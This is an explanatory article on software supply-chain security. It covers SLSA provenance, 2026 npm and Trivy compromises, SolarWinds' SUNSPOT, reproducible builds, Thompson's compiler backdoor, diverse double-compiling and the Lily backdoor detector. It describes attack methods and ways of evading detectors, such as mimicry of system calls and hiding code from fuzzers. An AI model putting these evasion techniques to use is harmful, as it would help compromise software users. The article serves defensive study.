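A branch is a line of development, and a protected one, usually including the main branch, accepts changes only under set rules.

Build records are much harder to forge at Build Level 3 than at Level 2. According to the SLSA specification, forging a Level 2 record may be easy for someone who tries, but forging a Level 3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond the capabilities of most adversaries.

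These levels would have made the attack on xz harder. If distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted platform had built from the Git repository, Tan would have had to commit the altered script or change the build workflow. At Source Level 4, another maintainer would also have had to approve the change.

A SLSA level applies to one artifact, not to its dependencies. SLSA also doesn't address the threat from producers who deliberately publish malicious software, although it aims to reduce the risk from insiders in an organisation that users otherwise trust.

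### Four attacks on npm packages in 2026

On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. The attacker first gained access to the lead maintainer's computer, according to the project's post-mortem, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). The attacker used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to deceive the maintainer. The malicious versions added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, which ran a script during installation and downloaded a program to control the machine remotely. They stayed available for between two and three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack*.

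Infosecurity Magazine reported that genuine axios releases came from GitHub Actions with provenance. The attacker used stolen credentials to upload the two malicious releases directly, without provenance. A rule rejecting any release that lacks the project's usual provenance would have blocked at least version 1.14.1, but VentureBeat (2026) pointed out that npm had no such rule.

Accounts differ on how far axios had adopted trusted publishing. The United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* reports that the project had set it up for the 1.x versions, but that the workflow still supplied a long-lived token, which npm uses when it receives both. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) wrote in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that the project had not yet adopted trusted publishing. If the older 0.x versions normally had no provenance, its absence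 from 0.30.4 would not have been a warning. Willison suggests another warning sign, the lack of a matching GitHub release, which applied to both malicious versions.

A check for missing provenance forces attackers to publish through the project's workflow, as several did later in the year. In this attack, that would have required a change to the public repository or its build, where others might have seen it. If the attacker had published that way, the provenance itself would have been no help, as the blog Adventures in Nodeland points out, because it would have identified the real maintainer, whose GitHub account the attacker controlled.

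TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, all with valid attestations. The attacker first opened a pull request from a copy of the repository. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from pull requests like this with the main repository's privileges, and the attacker's code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that different workflows share. When the release workflow later used the cache, it ran the malicious code, which read the identity token from the build machine's memory and published packages directly to npm.

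The attestations correctly gave TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so comparing them with the expected values would have revealed nothing. Checking the outcome of the two publishing runs would have raised suspicion, because both failed. Comparing the packages with earlier versions would also have shown a new, heavily disguised 2.3-megabyte file, which the company Socket describes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

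An attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used library for storing temporary data, and pushed a malicious commit straight to the main branch at 09:02 UTC on 4 August. Cycode, a security company, dates the malicious npm release to 09:35. OSV's *Malicious code in keyv (npm)* (2026) records that the project's real workflow built the release from the project's real repository, and that the release had a valid, signed attestation. The attack therefore needed no weakness in the build. Malware from the attack spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to a column in SC Media.

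A user who required evidence of two-party review would have rejected this release, but also keyv's legitimate releases if the project did not normally have a second reviewer. Comparing the release with the previous version would have been more practical. Vega's *Keyv and Cacheable npm Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that the compiled code was unchanged and that all the malicious behaviour was in added files that ran during installation.

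*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an investigation by the company CloudSEK into malware it called GHAPPIER. On 9 September, an attacker used the maintainer account of dforge-mcp, a server through which AI systems use other software, for 105 minutes. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch started the release workflow, and fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone present. The attestation gave the correct repository, workflow and commit, but the commit was the attacker's. CloudSEK points out that provenance shows where an artefact was built but does not show whether its source can be trusted.

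CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes what starts a release workflow. Here the alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish. Checking the commit against a list of reviewed commits would also have exposed the release. The SC Media column recommends turning off scripts that run during installation, which would have stopped the axios and keyv malware but not GHAPPIER, which started only when somebody launched the server.

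Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) describes how attackers in July exploited the same kind of workflow misconfiguration as at TanStack, but used it to steal the access token of AsyncAPI's automation account. They then pushed unauthorised commits to branches from which the project automatically published packages. These packages again had valid provenance.

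### SLSA's reply on TanStack

According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance meets only Build Level 2. SLSA was responding to StepSecurity and others, who had described TanStack's attestations as Level 3, which would mean that the strongest build level had failed. A Level 3 platform must stop one build from putting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and must keep the provenance signing key away from the build steps. SLSA says this isolation would have blocked the cache poisoning.

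The reply is convincing about the attack as it happened, because the malicious code reached the release workflow through the shared cache. It also shows that users have to find out separately what level a builder meets, because a valid signature does not establish that the build platform was isolated. Security companies that studied the attack got the level wrong. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so its users must trust whoever controls that workflow.

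Isolation would not have fixed the workflow that ran a stranger's code with the repository's privileges. SLSA acknowledges that this mistake is outside its scope and that attackers can exploit it in other ways, for example by stealing publishing credentials. Attackers stole AsyncAPI's credentials this way two months later.

SLSA also recommends monitoring for packages published during failed runs, which it believes would have detected the attack within minutes. According to the timeline in Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026), the first packages appeared at 19:20:39 UTC, and the run ended eight seconds later. TanStack's normal publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. The second set of packages appeared at 19:26:14 from a run that used the same poisoned cache. An alert would have come too late to stop the first set, but someone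 who reacted within five minutes might have prevented the second. For both sets, an alert would have shortened the time users could install the packages.

An attacker could avoid this alert by letting the tests pass before publishing. According to SLSA, someone who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that meets every expectation. Isolation and monitoring of failed runs do not address the keyv and GHAPPIER cases, where the platform correctly built what was in the repository. For these cases, SLSA relies on its Source track, which depends on users demanding evidence of how each commit was approved.

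### Version tags and pinned hashes

Developers often refer to a component by a version tag, a readable label such as 0.34.2 that points to a commit. Anyone with sufficient rights can usually move the tag to a different commit. A commit's hash depends on its contents and history, so a reference to the full hash cannot lead to altered code.

The difference mattered on 19 March 2026, when an attacker used stolen credentials to tamper with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically through a component called trivy-action. The attacker moved 76 of this component's 77 version tags to malicious commits. Projects that used those tags ran the malicious code without changing anything themselves.

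Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the attacker disguised each commit by copying the author, dates and message of the commit to which the tag had previously pointed. The only file that differed from the latest genuine code was a script that stole passwords and keys, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The forgery was still detectable because GitHub had signed the original commits and the new ones were unsigned. Some of the new commits were also dated 2021 or 2022, although the commit before them in the history was from March 2026.

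Some people who had pinned trivy-action to the full hash of a clean commit still downloaded malware, even though they continued to run that commit. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains that trivy-action versions before 9 April 2025 fetched a second component, setup-trivy, by its tag, and the attacker had moved those tags as well. A pinned hash covers only the files it identifies, so a verifier has to check whether those files download anything else and pin that too.

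GitHub can lock a release so that nobody can move its tag. According to the advisory, this feature protected the one tag that the attacker did not move. But the "Immutable" label on GitHub's page means only that a tag will not move again. Aqua Security found the label on the poisoned tags too, possibly because the attacker had locked them after moving them.

The attacker also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4, through the project's own release process. GitHub's list of malicious files includes an entry labelled as a signature for that version, so the attacker's copy was probably signed like any other release. For the older version 0.69.2, the advisory therefore recommends checking the signature and then its date in the transparency log. That signature was dated 1 March, more than two weeks before the attack.

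Many of the stolen credentials belonged to other projects that ran Trivy. Five days later, according to Akamai, the attackers published malicious versions of the Python package LiteLLM, using credentials reportedly taken from its build system.

### Checks that package managers and registries make

Few developers would carry out all these checks by hand, so much depends on what their tools do by default. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, tested whether 25 package managers would notice a compromised registry. Each ran in an isolated environment and downloaded popular packages through a proxy that added malicious code to them. The attack succeeded if a sample project then ran that code. Ryan assumed the attacker controlled every server that users contact directly, but not the signing keys stored behind those servers.

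Only Go's package manager and vcpkg, which serves C and C++, verified every package by default. Nine others, including npm and Rust's Cargo, did so if the project already had a lockfile. Five, including Python's pip, needed extra steps. The remaining nine, including Maven for Java and Composer for PHP, either had no suitable lockfile or had one but did not detect the change.

The results for signatures were worse. Only Go verified them by default. Six could do so after configuration, nine lacked a complete check, and the other nine had no signatures to verify. Go uses a public database of hashes, which transparency.dev's *Add tamper checking to a package manager* presents as a working example of a transparency log. The database lets a developer without a lockfile compare a download with the publicly recorded hash.

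Ryan's test covers a different attack from the four on npm. In those four, the registry correctly delivered what the attacker had uploaded, so the hashes and registry signatures would have matched. Better defaults would help if attackers start targeting the registries themselves, as Ryan expects if developers' accounts become harder to steal.

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, now looks for changes in provenance between releases. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* lists the conditions for a warning:

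- only some of a release's files have attestations;
- files in one release come from different repositories or build systems;
- the repository or workflow differs from that of an earlier release;
- a project that used to provide attestations has stopped.

The last condition would apply to a release like axios 1.14.1. Releases like those of TanStack and keyv would cause no warning, because they came from the usual repository and workflow. Legitimate changes, such as an organisation changing its name or moving its repository, will also cause some warnings. The warnings appear on a project's web page, so a developer who installs packages automatically may never see them.

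PyPI also has two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file, while SLSA build provenance links the file to a source commit and build instructions. PyPI's standard publishing tool creates the publish attestation by default, so a verifier who wants to compare commits should check that the project also provides build provenance.

Even incomplete provenance can help investigators after an attack. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, they published the first malicious releases through the project's workflow, with valid attestations. They uploaded a later batch using a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. Nesbitt notes that this difference let investigators tell the two groups apart.

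### Insiders who control the checks

All of these checks compare a release with rules that an insider may have the authority to change. In SLSA's Source track, an administrator can alter a project's history and its security policies. An administrator could turn off the review requirement, merge a malicious change and turn the requirement back on.

The track addresses this by recording whether each control was in force without interruption. If a project disables two-party review for one commit, its claim to continuous review has to start again from a later commit. The platform has to create this record at the time of the change, so the administrator cannot simply write it afterwards. A user who reads the record and requires an unbroken period of review would notice the gap, which the current settings would not show.

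An insider can also change the workflow without changing the review rule, as the GHAPPIER attacker did, or authorise a new repository or key to publish. Projects should therefore review workflow files the same way as code and require a second person to approve any change to who may publish. Users can keep their own record of the expected repository, workflow and signing identity where the project's administrators cannot edit it. If any of these changes, users can ask for an explanation through a channel other than the account that made the change.

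Automation accounts need particular attention because anyone who steals an account's token also gains any exemption it has from two-party review. The Source track allows a project to exempt a trusted robot permanently, provided that no single person can influence its identity or code. At both AsyncAPI and Trivy, attackers gained control of an automation account and used it to publish.

The division of rights also affects how quickly a project can respond. During the axios attack, another contributor tried to warn users, but the attacker used the maintainer's administrator rights to delete the report. A second administrator could have acted sooner, but the contributor could not remove the maintainer's rights and had to ask npm's staff for help, which came about three hours after the attack began.

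Two-party review requires two people, but a hosting platform can usually confirm only that two accounts were used. An attacker who builds up a second false identity, or steals a second account, can approve their own changes. The rule also depends on the project having enough people, and in xz the obvious second reviewer for Tan's changes was Collin, who was already overstretched.

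## Rebuilding the software independently

An attacker who controls the machine that builds a program can add a backdoor without changing the source code, so reviewers of the source won't find it. The vendor's signature on the program will still be genuine. A second party can detect the backdoor by building the same source on another machine and comparing the two programs byte for byte. If they differ and there is no innocent explanation, something interfered with one of the builds.

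Comparing independent builds works only if untampered builds match. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit. People or organisations that repeat builds to check them are called rebuilders.

### The attack on SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Orion contained malicious code from March 2020, but nobody detected it until December, according to the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021). Investigators named the backdoor SUNBURST.

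The security company CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate and found a second program, SUNSPOT, on a build server. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the program looked every second for MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build tool, and read its command line from memory to see whether it was building Orion. If so, SUNSPOT backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a malicious version before the compiler read it. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original.

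The attackers took care to avoid build errors, which developers would have investigated. SUNSPOT checked file hashes before swapping in the malicious version, probably to make sure it would fit the rest of the source. The inserted code also turned off compiler warnings around its own lines, so those lines produced no warnings in the build log.

SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Microsoft (2020) inferred from the valid signature that the attackers had reached the company's development or distribution systems, and found signs that they had practised by inserting empty pieces of code as early as October 2019. SolarWinds at first put the number of affected customers at up to 18,000, but by May 2021 it estimated fewer than 100, according to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*.

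A rebuild from the repository on a clean machine would have compiled the original InventoryManager.cs. The resulting library would have lacked the backdoor's almost 4,000 lines, and comparing the rebuilt files with the released ones would have identified that library as the one that differed.

Nobody outside SolarWinds could have rebuilt Orion independently, because its source was private. SolarWinds would have had to run a second build itself or give an auditor the source. It would also have had to make Orion's build reproducible and compare the files before signing them, since a rebuilder without the signing key can't reproduce the signature. The second build machine would have had to be out of the attackers' reach, because they had been inside SolarWinds' development environment and internal systems for nine months before their test run and might have infected another server on the same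 network.

*Attack on SolarWinds could have been countered by reproducible builds* (Wheeler, 2020), published days after the attack became public, proposed working in stages. Developers would first make important programs reproducible, and independent parties would then check the published binaries. Reproducibility protects users only if someone rebuilds the program and compares the result with the published binary.

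Rebuilding would also expose a poisoned cache like TanStack's, because a rebuilder does not share the original build environment. According to SLSA, users can install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. They are then safe from a compromise of the original build even if the two copies never match, but they have to trust the rebuilder.

### Why honest builds differ

Two untampered builds of the same source often differ. Levsen says timestamps are the most common cause, followed by build paths. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian report on Debian's policy, lists several others. The table gives the main causes and their usual fixes.

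| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the moment of the build into a program, manual or archive | Make tools use a fixed date, which the build supplies in a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Time zone | A tool converts the fixed date to local time | Use universal time |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder in which it ran | Build in the same folder, or have the compiler write a standard path |
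| File order | The disk lists files in no fixed order, and an archive keeps that order | Sort the list first |
| Compiler and library versions | Another version generates different machine code | Record every version and install exactly those |
| Random values | A tool gives each file a random serial number | Fix the value or use another tool |
| Parallel steps | Steps that run at the same time finish in a different order | Correct the build so that their order has no effect |

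Developers often find these causes by deliberately triggering them. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates much of this work, maintains disorderfs, a file system designed to behave inconsistently, for example by listing files in a different order. Another of its tools, strip-nondeterminism, removes known differences after a build. Some causes are obscure. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that the GNOME desktop's clock program stopped being reproducible because every build gave its sound files new serial numbers. A developer fixed this by switching to a different audio converter.

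### Debian's rebuilders and its new rule

When Debian's machines build a package, they write a file listing the exact version of every tool and library they used. The service reproduce.debian.net installs those versions, builds the package again and compares the result with the copy that Debian distributes. An older service varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences. Gevers (2026), of Debian's release team, calls it a stress test and argues that users care more about whether the binaries they actually run can be reproduced.

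Levsen reported the results for ordinary 64-bit PCs on 9 May 2026. Rebuilders had reproduced 97.2% of packages in forky, the next Debian release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current one. The rate for trixie's security updates was 82.7%, but the failures came from just 15 source packages.

Published reproducibility rates can differ widely because some count a package that fails to build as unreproducible. OpenNET's report from the same month gave a rate of 75.7% for Debian's development collection on these machines. Only 3% of the packages built differently, while 21% did not build at all. A failed build gives a verifier nothing to compare, so it is not evidence of tampering. Reproducible Builds later measured a rate of 95.4% for Debian's forky release in a stress test.

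Since 9 May 2026, Debian has automatically blocked new packages that nobody can reproduce from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) explains that the block also applies to updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

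The rule on lost reproducibility is the more useful one against an attacker, because tampering with the official build of a previously reproducible package would cause a mismatch and block the update. An attacker would do better to target one of the roughly 500 source packages that already fail to reproduce. An insider could also request an exception on plausible technical grounds, so a second person should check such requests.

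A user who relies on one rebuilder has only moved their trust from the official builder to that rebuilder. Levsen, who helps run Debian's service, asked his audience whether they wanted to trust only him, and invited them to set up their own rebuilders. Debian had five or six at the time. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes repro-threshold, a tool that lets a computer install a Debian package only if a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed it. In the demonstration, the tool requests signed statements from two rebuilders. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to make the official builder and enough rebuilders produce the same altered bytes.

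A drawback of this strictness is that every package the new one depends on must also be reproducible. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not.

### Python packages, containers and old releases

Few other collections come close to Debian's rates. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) writes that PyPI has no defined way to do reproducible builds, but thinks it could introduce one without any extra work for package publishers. Recording the tools used in each build would also help users find packages built with a tool that was later found to be compromised.

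The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises *No Snake Oil*, a study of 12,180 popular PyPI releases by Jens Dietrich and colleagues. They used two automatic rebuilding tools, which produced byte-identical packages in only 15.4% and 19.1% of cases. They then wrote a program that uses rules to remove harmless differences before comparing the packages. Under this comparison, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source counted as equivalent to the published package.

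Looser comparison makes rebuilding practical for many more packages, but each rule for ignoring a kind of difference assumes that the difference is harmless. An attacker who knows the rules can look for a way to hide code in the ignored differences. A verifier should therefore review the rules as carefully as the code and use byte-for-byte comparison wherever it works.

A rebuilder also has to find the right source code. In the same report, Yan Li and colleagues studied 2,984 PyPI packages and found that version tags seemed to lead to the right commit for about 85% of them. Searching for the rest would have meant auditing more than 10.3 million commits, but they reduced this to fewer than 65,000 by matching file contents.

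Containers, which package a program with most of the system it needs, are reproducible even less often. Oreofe Solarin studied 2,000 GitHub projects and found that only 56% of their container recipes still worked, and that 2.7% of those gave identical results without further adjustment.

A reproducible build may not stay reproducible. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched. Most of the failures came from dependencies that were no longer available. A rebuilder should therefore work soon after a release and keep copies of everything the build downloads.

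### What a matching rebuild establishes

A matching rebuild shows that particular tools produce the artifact from a particular source, but not that the source is free of backdoors. If an insider commits a backdoor, every honest rebuilder will compile it and get the same bytes as the official builder.

A rebuild's value also depends on which copy of the source was used. For example, rebuilding Debian's xz packages from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. In September 2026, Debian developers announced a set of tools for checking source packages. According to Phoronix's *debaudit Announced As Debian Source Package Auditor*, one tool compares Debian's copy of an archive with the original project's, and two others compare Debian's source files with a repository. The first tool would have missed the xz backdoor, because the project's own archive contained it.

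The tools that run during a build can cause the same problem. In *Reflections on Trust in the Software Supply Chain*, Long points out that any code that runs during a build can alter the output in the same way every time. This includes build plugins and testing libraries, which users of the finished program may never see on a list of its dependencies. If the project's instructions call for a malicious plugin, every rebuilder will install it, and their results will match.

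Long suggests comparing the program's structure with its source as well. For a Java program, software can list each function's fixed text and the other functions it calls, once from the source and once from the compiled file. If only the compiled version calls a function that runs system commands, something added that call during the build. The method has to allow for compilers that rearrange code. It also has to allow for tools that generate code during the build, so Long advises projects to generate that code beforehand and review it like the rest.

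### Thompson's attack on the compiler

The compiler is the hardest build tool to check, because people normally use one compiler to build the next. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a backdoor could survive in a compiler without appearing in any source code.

1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the source of the login program and, when compiling it, adds code that accepts a secret password.
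2. Add code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both of these changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile the altered source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Put the original, clean source back.

Anyone who now compiles the compiler's clean source with the official compiler gets another compiler with the backdoor. They can read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

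Ordinary rebuilding does not detect a subverted compiler. Debian's rebuilders install the same compiler version as the official builder, so they would all use the subverted one. Root.cz's *Reprodukovatelná kompilace aneb Debian proti CIA*, a Czech introduction to reproducible builds, notes that everyone would then get the same results from the same faulty process.

### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling is a test for Thompson's attack developed by David A. Wheeler, who presented it in 2005 and proved it correct, under stated assumptions, in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It requires the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and a second compiler T of independent origin. The test has four steps, in which X(S) means the binary that compiler X produces from S.

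1. Compile S with A to regenerate the suspect compiler: A′ = A(S).
2. Compile S with the second compiler: B₁ = T(S).
3. Compile S again with the result: B₂ = B₁(S).
4. Compare B₂ with A′ byte by byte.

Even if neither B₁ nor A has been subverted, their machine code normally differs because different compilers produced them. In that case, though, both implement the same source and behave the same way, so they should produce identical files when each compiles S. The test therefore compiles S twice on T's side.

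Suppose A contains Thompson's backdoor. A will insert the backdoor into A′, but A was not used to make B₂, so the two files will differ.

If they match, A′ corresponds to its source, and so does the original A if it is identical to A′. If A differs from A′, it could still contain a backdoor that affects other programs but does not copy itself into new compilers, so the verifier should use A′ from then on.

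A match is meaningful only under several assumptions:

- T can compile S correctly, and S does not depend on behaviour that the programming language leaves undefined;
- the compiler's build is reproducible;
- S includes everything that goes into the compiler;
- neither T nor anything else used in the test, such as the operating system or the comparison program, adds the same backdoor or hides it.

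If the first or second assumption fails, the test will probably raise a false alarm, but if the third or fourth fails, a subverted compiler may pass. The source S still needs review, because the test would reproduce any backdoor written openly in it.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC. The method exposed a backdoor planted in another of the four, a small Lisp compiler.

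The test can still work if both compilers have been subverted. It would pass wrongly only if T recognised S and made B₁ produce exactly the same altered bytes as A. An unrelated backdoor in T would either leave this compilation alone or cause a mismatch. T can therefore be slow or limited, or even contain other malicious code, as long as it does not carry this particular backdoor.

An attacker might still achieve this if somebody once used A to build T, because A could have inserted the necessary code into T even though different people wrote the two compilers. A verifier can choose a T that is older than A or was built on a different type of computer, and can repeat the test with several such compilers. An attacker would then need to have subverted all of them, which is much less likely but still possible.

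### Starting from a program small enough to read

Developers can also avoid relying on an existing compiler by bootstrapping, which means building a compiler up from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. The Linux distribution Guix has done this since 2023, starting from a 357-byte program that does little more than convert pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. A reader can compare each of its instructions with the processor's manual.

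That program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, and each stage comes from source that people can read. The early stages add labels and abbreviations for machine instructions. Later ones compile a simplified form of C, then enough of C to build a small compiler called TinyCC. TinyCC builds an old version of GCC, which is used to build newer versions up to the current one.

Thompson's backdoor could not enter this chain through an inherited compiler binary, because there is none. But Guix still uses an existing operating system kernel and a program of about 25 megabytes to run the build steps, and either could in principle interfere with the files. Somebody also has to read the source code for every stage, which totals far more than 357 bytes.

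A compiler built this way would be a good T for Wheeler's test because it has so few ancestors. In a master's thesis announced in February 2026, Laurent Huberdeau argues for using the shell, the standard program for typing commands on Unix-like systems, for the same purpose. Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can build itself and TinyCC from readable source using any shell that follows the POSIX standard. Different people have written many such shells, so a verifier could run the build in several of them and compare the results. An attacker would have to subvert all of those shells in the same way or hide the backdoor in pnut's source.

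## Comparing a program's behaviour with a baseline

Rebuilding a program from source won't expose a backdoor that an insider committed to that source, because every honest rebuild will contain it. A verifier can also run the program and watch what it does. Most programs do the same few things every day, so a text editor that starts accepting network connections deserves a closer look, even if its signature and build record are valid. To notice such a change, the verifier needs a behavioural baseline, a record of what the program normally does.

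### What a baseline records

A program must go through the operating system to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. Each request it makes is a system call. On Linux, for example, a program uses "open" for a file, "connect" for a network connection and "execve" to run another program. Standard tools can log these calls without access to the source code. A verifier can also keep simpler records, such as the network addresses a program contacts or the time it takes.

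| Record | Example of a suspicious change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | A file server starts a command shell for the first time | A change in the program's own calculations, such as a weaker encryption key |
| Network destinations | A build job contacts an address it has never used | Data sent to an address the program already uses |
| Files | A compression tool reads the user's login keys | Misuse of files the program normally reads |
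| Timing | Logins become slower, as they did with xz | Hidden code that runs quickly or rarely |

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by putting programs through as many ordinary uses as they could think of and by recording programs while people used them for real work. It is easier to keep attacks out of a laboratory record, but the record omits whatever the testers did not think of. A live record reflects actual use but may include an attack already under way. Either kind can lack rare legitimate events, such as a yearly clean-up or the handling of a full disk, and these will cause false alarms later.

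### Short sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by which system calls occur close together. Suppose a mail program calls open, read, write, read, write, close. The verifier slides a window three calls wide along this list and stores the four sequences it finds: open-read-write, read-write-read, write-read-write and read-write-close. If the program later calls open, read, execve, that sequence is not in the store, and a run with many such mismatches is suspicious.

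This definition of normal stayed stable in early experiments with standard Unix programs. Forrest and colleagues also used it to detect several common attacks on sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which sends files to a printer.

An attacker who knows the stored sequences can try to make only calls that match them. Wagner and Soto, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this a mimicry attack and used it to defeat a published detector. The attacker can pad the malicious calls with harmless ones, such as an attempt to open a file that does not exist, until every short sequence in the attack also occurs in normal use. Some later detectors made mimicry harder by also recording each call's arguments, such as which file a program opened.

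Early work of this kind was mostly about outsiders who break into a running program and have to imitate its normal behaviour. An insider has an easier task, because they help write the program and so help decide what is normal.

### How Lily compares two versions

A new version of a program often behaves differently for good reasons. Lily, the backdoor detector built by Kokkonis and colleagues, handles these differences by running the old and new versions side by side. A project can run Lily on each commit, and a Linux distribution on each new release.

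Lily relies on fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. The fuzzer randomly changes existing inputs and keeps any that make the program run new code or take a new path through its code. The saved inputs build up from one version to the next. For each input, Lily records a system-call profile, which lists the kinds of system call the program made but not the calls' order, number or arguments.

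To check a new version, Lily takes these steps:

1. Run the inputs saved from earlier versions on the new version. The resulting profiles count as normal.
2. Fuzz the new version for ten minutes and record the profile of each input that the fuzzer keeps.
3. If an input's profile is among the normal ones, treat the input as safe.
4. Otherwise, run the same input on the old version. If the profile is the same there, treat the input as safe. If it differs, report a possible backdoor.

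Let N be the set of normal profiles, and let P_old(x) and P_new(x) be the profiles that input x produces on the old and new versions. Lily reports x if P_new(x) is not in N and P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x). The new version's profile must be atypical of that version and differ from the old version's profile on the same input.

Each condition removes a different kind of false alarm. If a release adds a log entry to every request, all its profiles may differ from the old version's, but the saved inputs produce the new profiles too, so they count as normal. If the fuzzer reaches an obscure error message for the first time, the resulting profile is atypical, but the old version produces the same one, so it isn't flagged.

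For example, when the fuzzer tries a user name containing ":)" on the backdoored vsFTPd server, the server runs code that no earlier input reached, so the fuzzer keeps the input. The server then opens a network port, waits for a connection and starts a shell. None of the saved inputs produces this combination of calls, and the older release does not produce it for the same user name, so Lily reports a backdoor.

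Lily also shows the reviewer which code to inspect. It takes the lines that the program ran on the suspicious input, keeps those that changed between the two releases, and highlights the ones that made the unusual system calls. The two vsFTPd releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report contained seven lines from one file. A programmer reading those lines can see that they give a stranger a shell.

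### Lily's results

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, including PHP, OpenSSL and SQLite. They reproduced three real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and used ten synthetic backdoors, such as a secret value in an image file that lets an attacker run commands. The 50 backdoored releases contain the same 13 backdoors in different versions of each program. They took the safe commits from the projects' histories and the releases from successive versions of Debian and Ubuntu. They repeated every ten-minute trial 20 times because fuzzing depends on chance.

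| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored changes | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Safe changes | 432 | 50 |
| Runs with a false alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| False alarms if Lily checks only for atypical behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| False alarms if Lily checks only for new behaviour | 10% | 58% |

The last two rows show how much Lily gains from requiring both conditions. A distribution that looked only for new behaviour would get an alarm on more than half of its safe updates.

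Lily detected every backdoor in at least one of the 20 runs, but its success rate varied between programs. It succeeded in only 31 of 80 runs on releases of the image library libpng because the harness (the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test) was immature.

Only seven of the 432 safe commits caused false alarms, and four of those were very large merges in PHP. Among the releases, two updates of the sound library libsndfile each set off an alarm in all 20 runs, accounting for 40 of the 43 false alarms. Running Lily again would not have cleared them. Because the false-alarm rate depends on so few updates, it could be several times higher or lower for other projects.

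The researchers had also assembled the set of 13 backdoors themselves, for an earlier detector. They had few alternatives, since real backdoors are rare and samples are hard to obtain. However, nobody designed these backdoors to evade Lily.

### Ways around Lily

Someone who knows about Lily may be able to avoid it altogether, because in many projects core maintainers can skip the automatic tests by adding a command to a commit message. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest that the hosting platform run Lily, outside the maintainers' control.

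An attacker can also put the backdoor where the fuzzer will not reach it. In 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. Coverage was nearly complete with the projects' newer harnesses, so a project can reduce this problem by improving its harness.

Splitting the attack into steps is less effective. The PHP attackers added their backdoor, removed it in an apparent correction, and then restored it by undoing the correction. Lily detected the backdoor in 80% of runs each time they added it. An attacker might instead add a harmless use of "system", a function that runs a command, and replace the command later. If the harmless version caused a new profile, Lily would flag it and the attacker would have to explain why the program needed it. A good enough explanation might satisfy the maintainers, as Tan's did for two years.

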